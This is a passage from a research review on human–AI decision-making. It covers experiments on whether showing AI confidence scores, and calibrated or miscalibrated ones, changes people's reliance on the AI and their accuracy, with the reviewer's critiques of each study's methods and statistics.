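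She can do better by taking her own confidence into account. Suppose she is confident on half the questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each, and guesses on the rest. When she guesses, she will agree with any advisor half the time, so she can't use agreement to tell the advisors apart. When she is confident, she will agree with the better advisor 74% of the time and with the worse one 58%, a difference of 16 points. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) propose in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that people use confidence-weighted agreement as a substitute for feedback.

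In the first experiment, 46 volunteers each did 500 trials in which they judged which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots. The program adjusted the difficulty so that they were right about 71% of the time. After giving their answer and their confidence in it, they saw a photograph of one of four advisors and heard a recorded voice say "I'm sure" or "I think" it was the left or right box. They could then revise their answer and confidence. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual trials.

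The four advisors in Pescetelli and Yeung's study each said "I'm sure" half the time, but they differed in how often they were right overall and in how much more often they were right when they said they were sure. Pescetelli and Yeung call the second property calibration, but it is discrimination.

| Advisor | Right answers out of 10 | Right when "sure" | Right when "I think" |
|---|---|---|---|
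| Accurate, informative confidence | 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Accurate, uninformative confidence | 8 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Inaccurate, informative confidence | 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Inaccurate, uninformative confidence | 6 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Volunteers trusted accurate advisors more than inaccurate ones, and advisors with informative confidence more than those without. The more trusted advisors also influenced them more. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between volunteers with and without feedback, but each group had only 23 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the group without feedback, the effects of accuracy and informative confidence were clear in how far volunteers revised their confidence but only borderline in their ratings of trust.

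Volunteers did not make full use of the advice. They tended to trust accurate advisors more, although the most useful of the four was the inaccurate advisor whose confidence was informative. Someone who followed her when she was sure and did the opposite when she wasn't would be right 9 times out of 10.

This experiment can't show whether people weighted each agreement by their own confidence or counted all agreements equally, because in simulations both rules favoured the same advisors. Pescetelli and Yeung separated the rules in two further experiments, where the advisors' errors were correlated with the participants' own. They conclude that a model that uses the person's confidence explains the main patterns. Correlated errors also distorted trust when there was no feedback. For example, if the woman who is right 70% of the time had an advisor who made exactly the same mistakes, they would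 agree on every question. That advisor would look better to her than an independent one who is right 80% of the time but agrees with her on only 62% of questions.

### Face value or correction

Someone who knows an advisor's record could correct the advisor's stated confidence, as a user can correct an overconfident AI's scores. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers or take confidence at face value?*, studied whether people do this when choosing between two advisors. They found that only the chosen advisor's confidence affected participants' confidence in their decision.

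Ignoring the confidence of an adviser they disagree with can leave people much too sure of their answer. If one adviser gives answer A an 80% chance and another, independent adviser gives answer B a 70% chance, adding their log-odds gives A only about a 63% chance. A person who chooses A and ignores the second adviser's confidence would stay at 80%.

Pescetelli and Yeung's data suggest that people correct somewhat for an advisor's record. Overall, "I'm sure" influenced volunteers more than "I think", and the gap was wider for advisors whose confidence was informative. Of the two groups of volunteers, however, only the one that had feedback showed a statistically reliable widening of the gap. That fits the results of Sah and colleagues, whose participants relied on confidence when they could not see the advisor's accuracy.

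### From people to machines

Some of these findings should carry over to AI, because many of the "human" advisors were simulated. The advisor in the weight-guessing studies was a line of text with a percentage, and those in the dots task were photographs with recorded voices. Ten of the twelve studies in Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 paper presented the advice as coming from a statistical model.

People also seem to attribute confidence to an AI system that shows no confidence score. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants estimated how confident people and AI systems were, although they knew nothing about how the AI reached its decisions. In one experiment, participants received advice from another person or an algorithm and reversed their own choice in about 30% of disagreements.

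The social side of confidence is less likely to carry over to AI scores. Van Zant (2021) describes advice-giving as a social act in which advisors have strategic reasons to depart from their private judgment. A listener can allow for a salesman's motive to sound certain. A classifier has no such motive, but its score can be too high because of how developers trained it, and users have no everyday experience with that kind of error.

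Human advisors and AI systems also differ in accountability. A witness who wrongly claims certainty loses credibility, which gives other witnesses a reason to be careful. An AI's scores do not become more cautious when users stop trusting them, unless the developer changes the system. The user or the developer then answers for a bad decision, though neither vouched for that particular score as a witness vouches for her testimony.

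However, an AI's record is easier to compile. A developer can run a model on thousands of cases with known answers and publish how often it was right at each level of confidence, whereas few human advisors leave a record that long. Users would still have to look up the record, and participants in the study by Sah and colleagues were least inclined to do so when the advisor sounded most certain.

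## Experiments that compare showing a score with hiding it

The most direct way to test the effect of a confidence score is to show some people the AI's answer with the score and others the answer alone. If people are assigned to the groups at random and nothing else on the screen changes, any reliable difference in their decisions comes from the score. Published comparisons seem to disagree about how the score affects accuracy, with some reporting a gain, others no change, and one a loss.

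### The income experiment

The 2020 income experiment by Zhang and colleagues varied whether participants saw the AI's score, whether they saw its prediction, and whether the AI knew the marital status of the person being judged. Nine of the 72 participants were assigned to each of the eight combinations. Scores appeared as a number of times out of 10, and each participant judged eight cases from each ten-point band of scores.

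Participants who could not see the AI's prediction still had to decide whether to hand it each case. For them, the switch rate was the share of all cases they handed over, not just the cases where they and the AI disagreed.

Participants who saw scores switched more often overall (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035), but the effect depended strongly on the score (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). Above 80%, they switched clearly more often than participants without scores. Between 60% and 80% there was little difference, and below 60% they seemed to switch slightly less. Among participants without scores, the switch rate did not vary reliably across score bands, so they apparently could not tell which predictions deserved more trust.

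The pattern was much the same whether or not participants saw the AI's prediction. Those who knew only that the AI was right "9 times out of 10" on such cases were more willing to hand a case over to the AI. This is good evidence that scores improved trust calibration, since the effect was large and each participant saw cases from all five confidence bands.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between people who saw scores and people who did not. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had also expected people with AI help to be more accurate than the AI alone on low-score cases, but they were not.

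### Why better trust calibration did not raise accuracy

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Their data support this, because participants were less accurate than the AI in every score band, although the gap was smaller at low scores. A participant who knew only the score and wanted to follow whoever was more likely to be right should therefore have followed the AI every time, so the scores could not have raised that participant's accuracy above the AI's 75%.

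They could still have brought people closer to 75%, since more switching to a more accurate adviser should help. A short calculation shows how much. Each extra switch gains a right answer if only the AI was right and loses one if only the person was. The shares of those two kinds of case differ by exactly as much as the two accuracies do, so if the score makes people switch more often regardless of who is right:

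change in joint accuracy = change in switch rate × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

With the AI 10 percentage points more accurate than people, switching to its answer 20 points more often on every kind of case would add only 2 points of accuracy. In the experiment, switching rose mainly in the two confidence bands above 80%, which made up two-fifths of the trials. If people trailed the AI by 15 points in those bands and switched 20 points more often, their accuracy would rise by 3 points there and 1.2 points overall.

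The formula does not include how often the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes reduce the number of disagreements, but they remove equal numbers of cases where switching to the AI's answer would help and cases where it would hurt. Shared difficulty matters because it leaves no group of low-score cases in which people do better by trusting themselves.

To give half the participants information that the AI lacked, the experiment had them work with a version that did not use marital status, which the screen marked as extra information for them. This made no significant difference to how often they switched. But the AI was right on 83% of a test set without marital status and 84% with it, so the extra fact probably helped participants little too. The experiment therefore leaves open whether scores would help people who know something important that the AI doesn't.

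### How large a gain the experiment could detect

With 40 yes-or-no trials of this difficulty, luck alone would spread participants' accuracy scores with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Real differences in skill add to that, so assuming a total standard deviation of 7 points is fairly optimistic. Even then, a comparison of two cells of nine people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain were about 10 points. That is the entire accuracy gap between people and the AI, or what people would gain by going from never following the AI to always following it.

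The main test was more sensitive because it pooled the cells and compared two groups of 36 people. It could reliably detect a gain of about 5 points, but by the formula above, scores would have had to raise the switch rate uniformly by nearly 50 points to produce a gain that large. Detecting a 2-point gain would take about 190 people per group, and a 1-point gain about 770.

The null result on accuracy rules out a large benefit in this task, but it is almost no evidence for or against a benefit of the expected size. Accuracy was also less likely to improve because many cases had low scores, and showing the score hardly changed behaviour in those cases.

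### Three image classifiers of different accuracy

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) tested whether the effect depends on how good the AI is. On Mechanical Turk, 135 people each sorted 192 images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The images had eight levels of visual noise, and the noisiest were hard to recognise. Participants chose a category, saw the AI's advice, chose again, and then learned the right answer.

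The advice came from one of three versions of VGG-19, an image-recognition network that was already old by 2023. The version with no training on the noisy images did worse than people, the one with a little training roughly matched them, and the one with much more training did better. Each participant worked with one version throughout and either saw its confidence or didn't. This made six groups of 20 to 24 people.

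| AI's accuracy compared with people's | Effect of showing confidence on odds of a right final answer | Effect on odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Similar | no significant effect | 41% higher |
| Better | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These effects look larger as changes in odds than as changes in accuracy. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the changes in the middle column would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points with the best classifier and lower it by about 6 with the worst.

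The result for the worst classifier fits the formula, since people changed their answers more often in response to an AI that was less accurate than they were. The result for the best classifier needs another explanation, because people changed their answers less often but their final answers were more accurate. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues propose that participants who could see when the AI's confidence was low kept the answers they were sure of. Without that information, people may have deferred to a good classifier even when its confidence was low.

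But the two displays differed in more than confidence. Participants in the hidden-confidence groups saw only the AI's top category, in a fixed shade of green. The others saw all 16 categories, with darker greens for more probable answers, so they also saw the AI's second and third choices. A person deciding between "dog" and "bear" could see that the AI's top answer was "cat" but that it gave "dog" some chance too. The gain with the best classifier may have come partly from these alternatives. Because the study counted any change of answer, some of the changes could have been moves to the AI's second choice. The display also had no digits, so the experiment tested a colour scale rather than a numeric score.

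The margins of error on accuracy may also be too narrow. The regressions, as Tejeda Lemus and colleagues describe them, adjust for the noise level but not for differences between people, so they treat 192 answers from one person like answers from 192 people. If people's underlying accuracy varied with a standard deviation of just 6 or 7 percentage points, the margins should be about twice as wide, and neither the gain nor the loss would be statistically significant.

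The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its confidence may have misled people. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues say they can't separate this from the effect of its low accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Barbosa and colleagues that used a different image task, in which people saw class probabilities with an AI's labels for pictures of animals. The probabilities brought no significant improvement and sometimes made people more sceptical, especially when the animals were hard to tell apart.

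### A gain in a larger sample

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found the clearest benefit from showing a score. Each of the 445 participants did one of three tasks: predicting income from the same census data that Zhang and colleagues used, judging credit risk, or predicting whether a student would pass. The AI was a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. One group had no AI help, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a graphic of its probability. Participants made 40 decisions and learned the right answer after each.

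Showing the prediction raised accuracy well above that of people working alone, and adding the probability raised it a little further (p = .049). Judging by the test statistics, the second gain was about a quarter the size of the first. It was also about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 2 percentage points if individual scores varied as assumed above for the income experiment. Participants who saw the probability were no slower, and their own confidence matched their accuracy better.

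Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis and used about 150 people per condition, so their result is stronger evidence than a similar one from a small exploratory study. However, the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of .05, and a slightly less favorable sample would have produced another null result.

Participants gave only one answer, with the AI's advice already on the screen, so we can't tell how often the probability changed their minds. They may have become better at spotting the AI's mistakes, or they may have followed it more. Following it more would have been enough to raise accuracy, because the AI was right on 76% to 88% of the cases, depending on the task, and was more accurate than nearly every participant. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw just the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw the probability. Marusich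 and colleagues attribute these low numbers to people and the AI having the same information.

They describe the probabilities as well calibrated and suggest that poor calibration may explain other researchers' weaker results. They produced the probabilities by running the random forest on 100 slightly altered copies of each case. They checked them against the right answers using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). Low Brier scores coincided almost perfectly with correct predictions.

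That check can't detect overconfidence. A two-class AI predicts correctly when it gives the true class more than 50%, which is the same as a squared error below 0.25. An AI that reported 99% confidence in every prediction would therefore also pass, with tiny errors when right and huge ones when wrong. The expected calibration error would reveal the overconfidence.

A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four graphics that showed the probability as a single value or a range, and as a needle or a set of dots. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the graphics. Everyone saw some form of uncertainty, so this experiment did not repeat the comparison between showing it and hiding it.

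### When the probability changes what to do

In all these tasks, a person does best by picking the answer most likely to be right, so a score can help only by changing which answer seems most likely. When one mistake is worse than the other, however, the probability matters even if nobody doubts the AI's answer. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) describes a game by Roulston and colleagues in which players used a snow forecast to decide when to salt roads. Players made more money if the forecast came with error bars.

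Experiments that grade answers as right or wrong don't measure this benefit. They may understate how useful a confidence score is to a doctor deciding whether to order a cheap test, although none of the AI experiments described here measured that.

### Displays that make people follow the AI more

A display of uncertainty can also increase reliance even when it contains no information about which advice to follow. McGrath and colleagues asked 95 people to estimate the monthly rents of apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants made a first estimate, saw the prediction of a simple statistical model, and could then revise their estimate. Some saw only the predicted rent, while others also saw a curve showing the probabilities the model assigned to other rents.

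The experimenters drew the curves by hand in four shapes: a narrow one with a standard deviation of $80, a wide one with a standard deviation of $250, one with a long tail of high rents, and one with two peaks. People who saw any of the curves ended up closer to the model's prediction than people who saw none. This was odd for the two-peaked curve, because the model's prediction was marked in the dip between the peaks, where the rent was unlikely to be according to the curve.

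Each participant saw a curve of the same shape and width for every apartment, so the curves could not show which predictions deserved more trust. The study also could not measure gains in accuracy, because McGrath and colleagues treated the model's prediction as the true rent when they awarded bonuses, so agreeing with the model counted as being accurate. Their finding resembles the small persuasive effect that Gaertig and Simmons found for fixed-width intervals. A similar effect could explain the gain that Marusich and colleagues found.

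*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested for the opposite effect, less reliance on wrong advice. Fifty people, mostly young and none with training in skin cancer, judged 15 photographs of skin lesions as benign or cancerous. They then saw a neural network's answer and could change their own. One group saw no score. Another saw the network's raw score as a percentage, a third saw a calibrated percentage, and a fourth saw the calibrated score as counts, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and be right about 51 of those 72.

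Without a score, participants who were initially right switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8 of 18 cases (44%). With the three kinds of score, the rates were 50%, 61% and 57%. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that scores protected people from bad advice.

The wording did seem to affect trust calibration. Only the group that saw counts switched more often when the AI was more confident. This fits the income experiment, which also expressed scores as counts. But each version had only about a dozen participants, and the analysis treated their repeated choices as independent.

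### Language models

Two recent experiments compared showing a language model's stated confidence with hiding it. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people yes-or-no reasoning questions, generated by a program so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Participants answered and stated their confidence. Some then saw only the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, while others also saw the model's confidence. A control group could revise their answers without any advice. All three models date from 2024 and have since been overtaken by newer ones.

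Seeing a model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Also seeing the model's confidence made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did make people surer of themselves. Participants started out about 4 points overconfident, and their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the confidence.

People who were less sure than most gained 8.6 points of accuracy when they saw only the AI's answer and 11.9 points when they also saw its confidence score. Their overconfidence rose by 7.0 points with the answer alone and by 14.1 points with the score. If the extra accuracy is real, showing the score helped these users answer correctly but also made them more overconfident, so those who act on how sure they feel may risk too much on an answer that is only slightly more likely to be right.

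The models' confidence scores were informative but hard to interpret. When GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 gave a score of 100%, its answer was right roughly 80% to 86% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points when the score fell by 10. An answer that either model scored at 90% therefore had only about a 55% to 60% chance of being right. A participant who was 70% sure of the opposite answer should have kept it, but would have switched if she took the score at face value.

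In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used eight hard medical questions with pre-generated answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Half the answers were wrong by design. The 192 participants did not work in medicine, and they could follow the links in the answers or search the web before deciding. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty. A second group saw the model's own stated uncertainty for the whole answer, shown as the length of a red bar. Two other groups saw uncertainty for individual words or steps of the argument.

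Participants were right 65.7% of the time without the confidence score and 61.7% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They accepted 83% of the model's right answers and 52% of its wrong ones without the score, compared with 77% and 55% with it. The gap between the two acceptance rates was smaller with the score, but Villavicencio and colleagues found no reliable effect on this gap either. They suspect that the model's confidence in its wrong answers was too high to make people doubt them, and that the questions were too hard for many participants even with a search engine.

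The researchers planned the sample to detect a doubling of the odds of a right answer, which would mean a rise from 65.7% to about 79%. An honest score would have had to work extraordinarily well to produce that gain, so the study can't exclude a benefit of several percentage points, or a similar loss.

### What separates gains from null results

The table compares the experiments by Zhang, Tejeda Lemus, Marusich and Villavicencio and their colleagues on the features most likely to explain their results.

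| Experiment | More accurate alone | Could people correct the AI on its hard cases? | Calibration | People with and without the score | Accuracy with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | AI, 75% to 65% | No, they did worse at every score level | Good | 36 and 36 | No reliable change |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, best classifier | AI | Unclear | Better than the worst classifier | 20 and 21 | Higher |
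| Same, middle classifier | About equal | Unclear | Better than the worst classifier | 23 and 24 | No reliable change |
| Same, worst classifier | People | Probably | Worst of the three | 23 and 24 | Lower |
| Marusich and colleagues | AI, for nearly everyone | Unlikely, since both had the same information | Not properly tested | 148 and 150 | Slightly higher |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Unclear, AI right on 50% | Sometimes, with a web search | Probably overconfident | 48 and 48 | No reliable change |

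The AI's accuracy relative to people's fits the pattern best. Both gains came from an AI that was more accurate than people, and the loss came from one that was less accurate. This is consistent with the idea that showing confidence often works by making people follow the AI more. The best image classifier is an exception, because people changed their answers less in that case.

The AI was also better than people in the income experiment, which found no gain, probably because its sample was too small. Under the same assumption about the spread of scores, Marusich and colleagues could reliably detect gains as small as a little over 2 points, while Zhang and colleagues could reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more. If the true benefit were 2 points in both experiments, one could easily produce a significant result and the other a null result, so the two findings do not conflict.

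The role of shared errors remains largely untested, because no experiment varied them independently of everything else. In the study by Sun and colleagues, people and models were unsure about different questions (the correlation between their confidence was only 0.08), so each should have been able to correct some of the other's errors. People could also have corrected the network in the skin-lesion experiment, where 86% of participants recognised one lesion as cancer before they saw any advice. The network wrongly called that lesion benign with a raw score of 94%, so any of them who trusted the score would have given up a correct diagnosis.

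## Experiments with overconfident and underconfident AI

In the experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, the least accurate image classifier was also the worst calibrated, so either fault could have misled people. Researchers can isolate the effect of calibration by keeping the AI's answers the same and changing only its confidence scores. This is easiest with a simulated AI, whose answers and scores the researchers write in advance.

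### Different ways to miscalibrate an AI

Suppose an AI gives 20 answers. It scores ten of them at 80% and gets eight right, and scores the other ten at 60% and gets six right. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but an experimenter could distort them in several ways. The last column of the table shows the joint accuracy of the AI and a person who is right 65% of the time alone and follows the AI only when its score is above 65%.

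| Scores shown | Average score | Expected calibration error | Discrimination (AUROC) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 80% and 60% | 70% | 0 | 0.62 | 72.5% |
| Ten points added: 90% and 70% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 70% |
| Ten points removed: 70% and 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 72.5% |
| Stretched: 90% and 50% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 72.5% |
| Shuffled: 80% and 60%, each right 7 times in 10 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 67.5% |

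All four altered sets have the same calibration error, but they affect her differently. Adding ten points hurts her because it raises the scores on the AI's weaker answers above her own 65% accuracy, so she follows the AI where she would do better alone. Removing ten points makes no difference to her, but it would hurt someone who is right 75% of the time, because they would now ignore the AI's better answers. If she knew the AI's record, she could correct for added, removed or stretched points by changing the score at which she starts following the AI. This would not work for the shuffled scores, which no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

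### Scores that are ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the average confidence score shown by a simulated AI. They recruited 126 people online to say whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then answered again. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs, while people without AI help were right on 65%. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third, and individual scores were within 15 points of the group's average. Participants did 10 practice photographs, filled in a survey and then did 30 more photographs, with no feedback at any point.

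The overconfident AI led to more over-reliance, with a "misuse rate" of 41% compared with 28% for the well-calibrated AI. The underconfident AI led to more under-reliance, with a "disuse rate" of 83% compared with 73% for the well-calibrated AI. Both differences were statistically significant (p < .001).

These rates are not shares of disagreements, because people switched in 57% of their disagreements with the well-calibrated AI and so cannot have rejected about 73% of the advice they disagreed with. The disuse rate must therefore include photographs on which the person already had the right answer. Combined with the gains in accuracy, the disuse rate implies the following averages for each participant's 30 photographs.

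| AI's average score | Switch rate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |

The misuse rate seems to be the share of a person's switches that were to a wrong answer, because that share is about 38% for the overconfident AI and 27% for the well-calibrated one.

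The overconfident AI made people give up more right answers than the well-calibrated AI did, but it did not help them correct more wrong ones, perhaps because there were few left that its advice could correct. If a person's errors are independent of the AI's and she is wrong on 35% of 30 photographs, she will receive right advice on about seven of those mistakes, and the well-calibrated group already corrected nearly six. The underconfident AI led people to correct about two fewer mistakes than the well-calibrated group and to keep less than one additional right answer.

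Participants had no feedback, so they could respond only to the scores they saw and couldn't tell whether those scores were well calibrated. An AI that was right 80% of the time and showed an average score of 80% would probably have caused just as much switching, but the switching would have helped participants.

Accuracy rose in every group, although Li and colleagues say that miscalibrated AI "hinders" collaboration. If participants started near 65%, they ended at about 72% with the overconfident or underconfident AI and 77% with the well-calibrated one, all above the AI's own accuracy of 70%. No group saw the AI's answers without scores, so the experiment can't show whether a score that is ten points off is worse than no score.

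Few participants noticed when the AI was miscalibrated. After the practice photographs, they chose whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI chose correctly, no better than guessing among three options. Most thought the AI was well calibrated, and the groups' ratings of trust did not differ reliably.

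Ten photographs are too few to reveal a ten-point gap between an AI's stated confidence and its accuracy, even to someone who knows every right answer. An AI with 80% accuracy will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

### Telling people about the miscalibration

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They explained the term with an example and made everyone stay on the page for at least ten seconds. Participants also learned whether each of their practice answers was right and, after the practice, how accurate they and the AI had been. They again got no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

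This time, 74% of people with the overconfident AI and 76% of those with the underconfident AI described it correctly. The question mostly tested memory, since they had just read the answer, but about a quarter still got it wrong.

Trust in both miscalibrated AIs was lower than in the first experiment. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the overconfident AI's scores reasonably fell from 4.9 to 4.2. But trust in its predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4, although they were as accurate as before. Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, even though participants had learned that its scores were too low, which should have raised their trust. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI by social standards, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill. The experiment did not test how long the loss of trust lasts.

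Accuracy hardly changed with the warning. With the overconfident AI, the switch rate fell from 70% to 46%, and the misuse rate from 41% to 32%. Over the 30 photographs, people kept about 1.7 more of their right answers but corrected about 1.5 fewer wrong ones. Advice raised their accuracy by 8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 without it. With the underconfident AI, the gains were 7.0 and 6.5 points. Even with the warning, both groups gained much less than the 12.5 points of the well-calibrated group.

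For the overconfident AI, the margin of error on the change is about 3 points either way. The warning and feedback therefore probably didn't recover all of the 4.7 points lost to overconfidence, but they might have recovered most of them. The comparison is also between two separate experiments. People in the second received the warning and feedback together, so we can't tell which changed their behaviour.

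The wording of the warning may have made people too cautious. Its example of an overconfident AI had confidence scores of 90% but was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off an 80% score would get 60%, and would keep her own answer if she thought she was right 65% of the time. If she took off the correct 10 points, she would get 70% and follow the AI. But the wording can't explain the result for the underconfident AI. The example for that AI also had a 20-point gap, which should have made people follow its advice too often, yet they followed it much less than the well-calibrated group did.

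Users who are warned that an AI is "overconfident" still have to work out how much to lower its confidence scores. A developer who knows the right amount could adjust the scores before showing them. Li and colleagues also regard properly calibrated scores as the real solution.

### High confidence on wrong answers

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of calibration. 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered, saw a simulated AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 50% of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about 26%. The AI's confidence was shown as an Italian phrase meaning highly, moderately or slightly confident.

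Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after "calibrated" advice and by only 2 points after "miscalibrated" advice. But Fregosi and colleagues use these words in an unusual way:

- Advice was calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (8 puzzles).
- It was miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (7 puzzles).
- The other 5 puzzles had medium confidence and belonged to neither group.

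In the calibrated cases, the advice was always right when it was labeled "highly confident" and always wrong when it was labeled "slightly confident." In the miscalibrated cases, this was reversed. Anyone who paid attention to the label would therefore gain more from the advice in the calibrated cases, so the difference of 18 points mainly shows that people paid attention to the label.

Calibration usually means how well an AI's confidence matches its accuracy across many answers. A well-calibrated AI will get one in five of its "80%" answers wrong, and Fregosi and colleagues would class each of those mistakes as miscalibrated if the 80% appeared as "highly confident". Their definition is closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, applied one case at a time. Participants also all used the same AI, rather than a calibrated one and a miscalibrated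 one. Its high and low confidence labels matched whether its answers were right or wrong in 8 of 15 cases, barely better than chance.

The confidence labels strongly influenced whether participants gave up correct answers. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, the odds that they would give up their answer were 0.46 if the AI was highly confident and 0.14 if it was only slightly confident, or roughly 32% and 12% of such cases. Fregosi and colleagues also report these odds as the effect of miscalibrated and calibrated advice, but this is the same comparison, because wrong advice is by definition miscalibrated when confidence is high and calibrated when it is low.

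Low confidence also made people reject good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, most people switched if the AI was highly confident, but only about one in seven switched if it was slightly confident. Li and colleagues found the same under-reliance with lower percentages.

The puzzles may explain part of the difference. Every participant saw the same advice on the same puzzles in the same order, so the comparison is also between one set of 8 puzzles and another set of 7. Fregosi and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. People gave up right answers less often for moderately confident wrong advice (odds of 0.07) than for slightly confident wrong advice (0.14), which suggests that the puzzles mattered, since the confidence label alone should have had the opposite effect.

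Participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the match between confidence and correctness without being told. But people also rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 compared with 1.87), so the small difference between calibrated and miscalibrated advice could appear because more of the calibrated cases had high confidence.

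### Correcting the scores of a real model

Nizri and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025 and corrected the scores of working models. They trained small neural networks to predict rain from Australian weather records and loan repayment from borrowers' details. They then adjusted the probabilities with isotonic regression, which moves each one towards the observed frequency without reversing the order of any two cases. The expected calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Accuracy stayed at about 80%, and discrimination could hardly change because the order stayed the same.

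In the rain task, 150 people each saw 20 probabilities of rain and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, saw the model's probability of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Participants learned the outcome each time. Each person saw one of five versions of the probabilities, with 30 people per version for rain and 35 for loans.

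Nizri and colleagues found that calibration made no reliable difference to trust and barely changed the correlation between the probabilities people saw and the ratings they gave. They conclude that calibration alone does not necessarily bring people's decisions closer to a model's predictions.

This does not contradict the result of Li and colleagues, because a correlation can't detect the kind of effect they found. It measures how consistently people follow the numbers, but not whether they follow them too much or too little. If a model overstates every chance of rain by ten percentage points, people may cancel too many outings, but the correlation can stay the same as long as they still cancel more readily at higher probabilities. With 30 or 35 people per version, the comparison of trust could also reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations.

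Another version did raise the correlation. It relied on prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used a γ of 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. With that value, people treat 90% like 79% and 10% like 17%. To compensate, the system deliberately miscalibrates the numbers by stretching them towards 0% and 100%, while keeping their order. For example, it shows a real 80% chance as more than 90%.

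People's ratings followed the stretched probabilities significantly more closely than the calibrated ones in both tasks. In a short conference version from May 2026, Nizri and colleagues infer that the method is useful both to people who depend entirely on a model and to those who use it as a second opinion. However, stretching can raise a correlation even if the theory is wrong about how people perceive probabilities. If ratings follow the displayed number with a fixed amount of random variation, spreading the numbers further apart increases the correlation. A higher correlation also doesn't mean better decisions, and Nizri and colleagues don't report whether people approved better loans.

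Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that exaggerating the confidence of AI advice can make people's decisions more accurate. The advice in their experiments was right 78% to 90% of the time.

### Varying accuracy as well as confidence

Li and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 70%, so they could not compare an overconfident AI with one whose accuracy matched the same high scores. Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, varied both confidence and accuracy in an online image-classification task in which each participant worked with several models. The effect of a model's accuracy depended on its confidence. In most cases, people found models with high confidence and low accuracy less trustworthy and trusted them less. They also performed worse with these models and took longer to decide.

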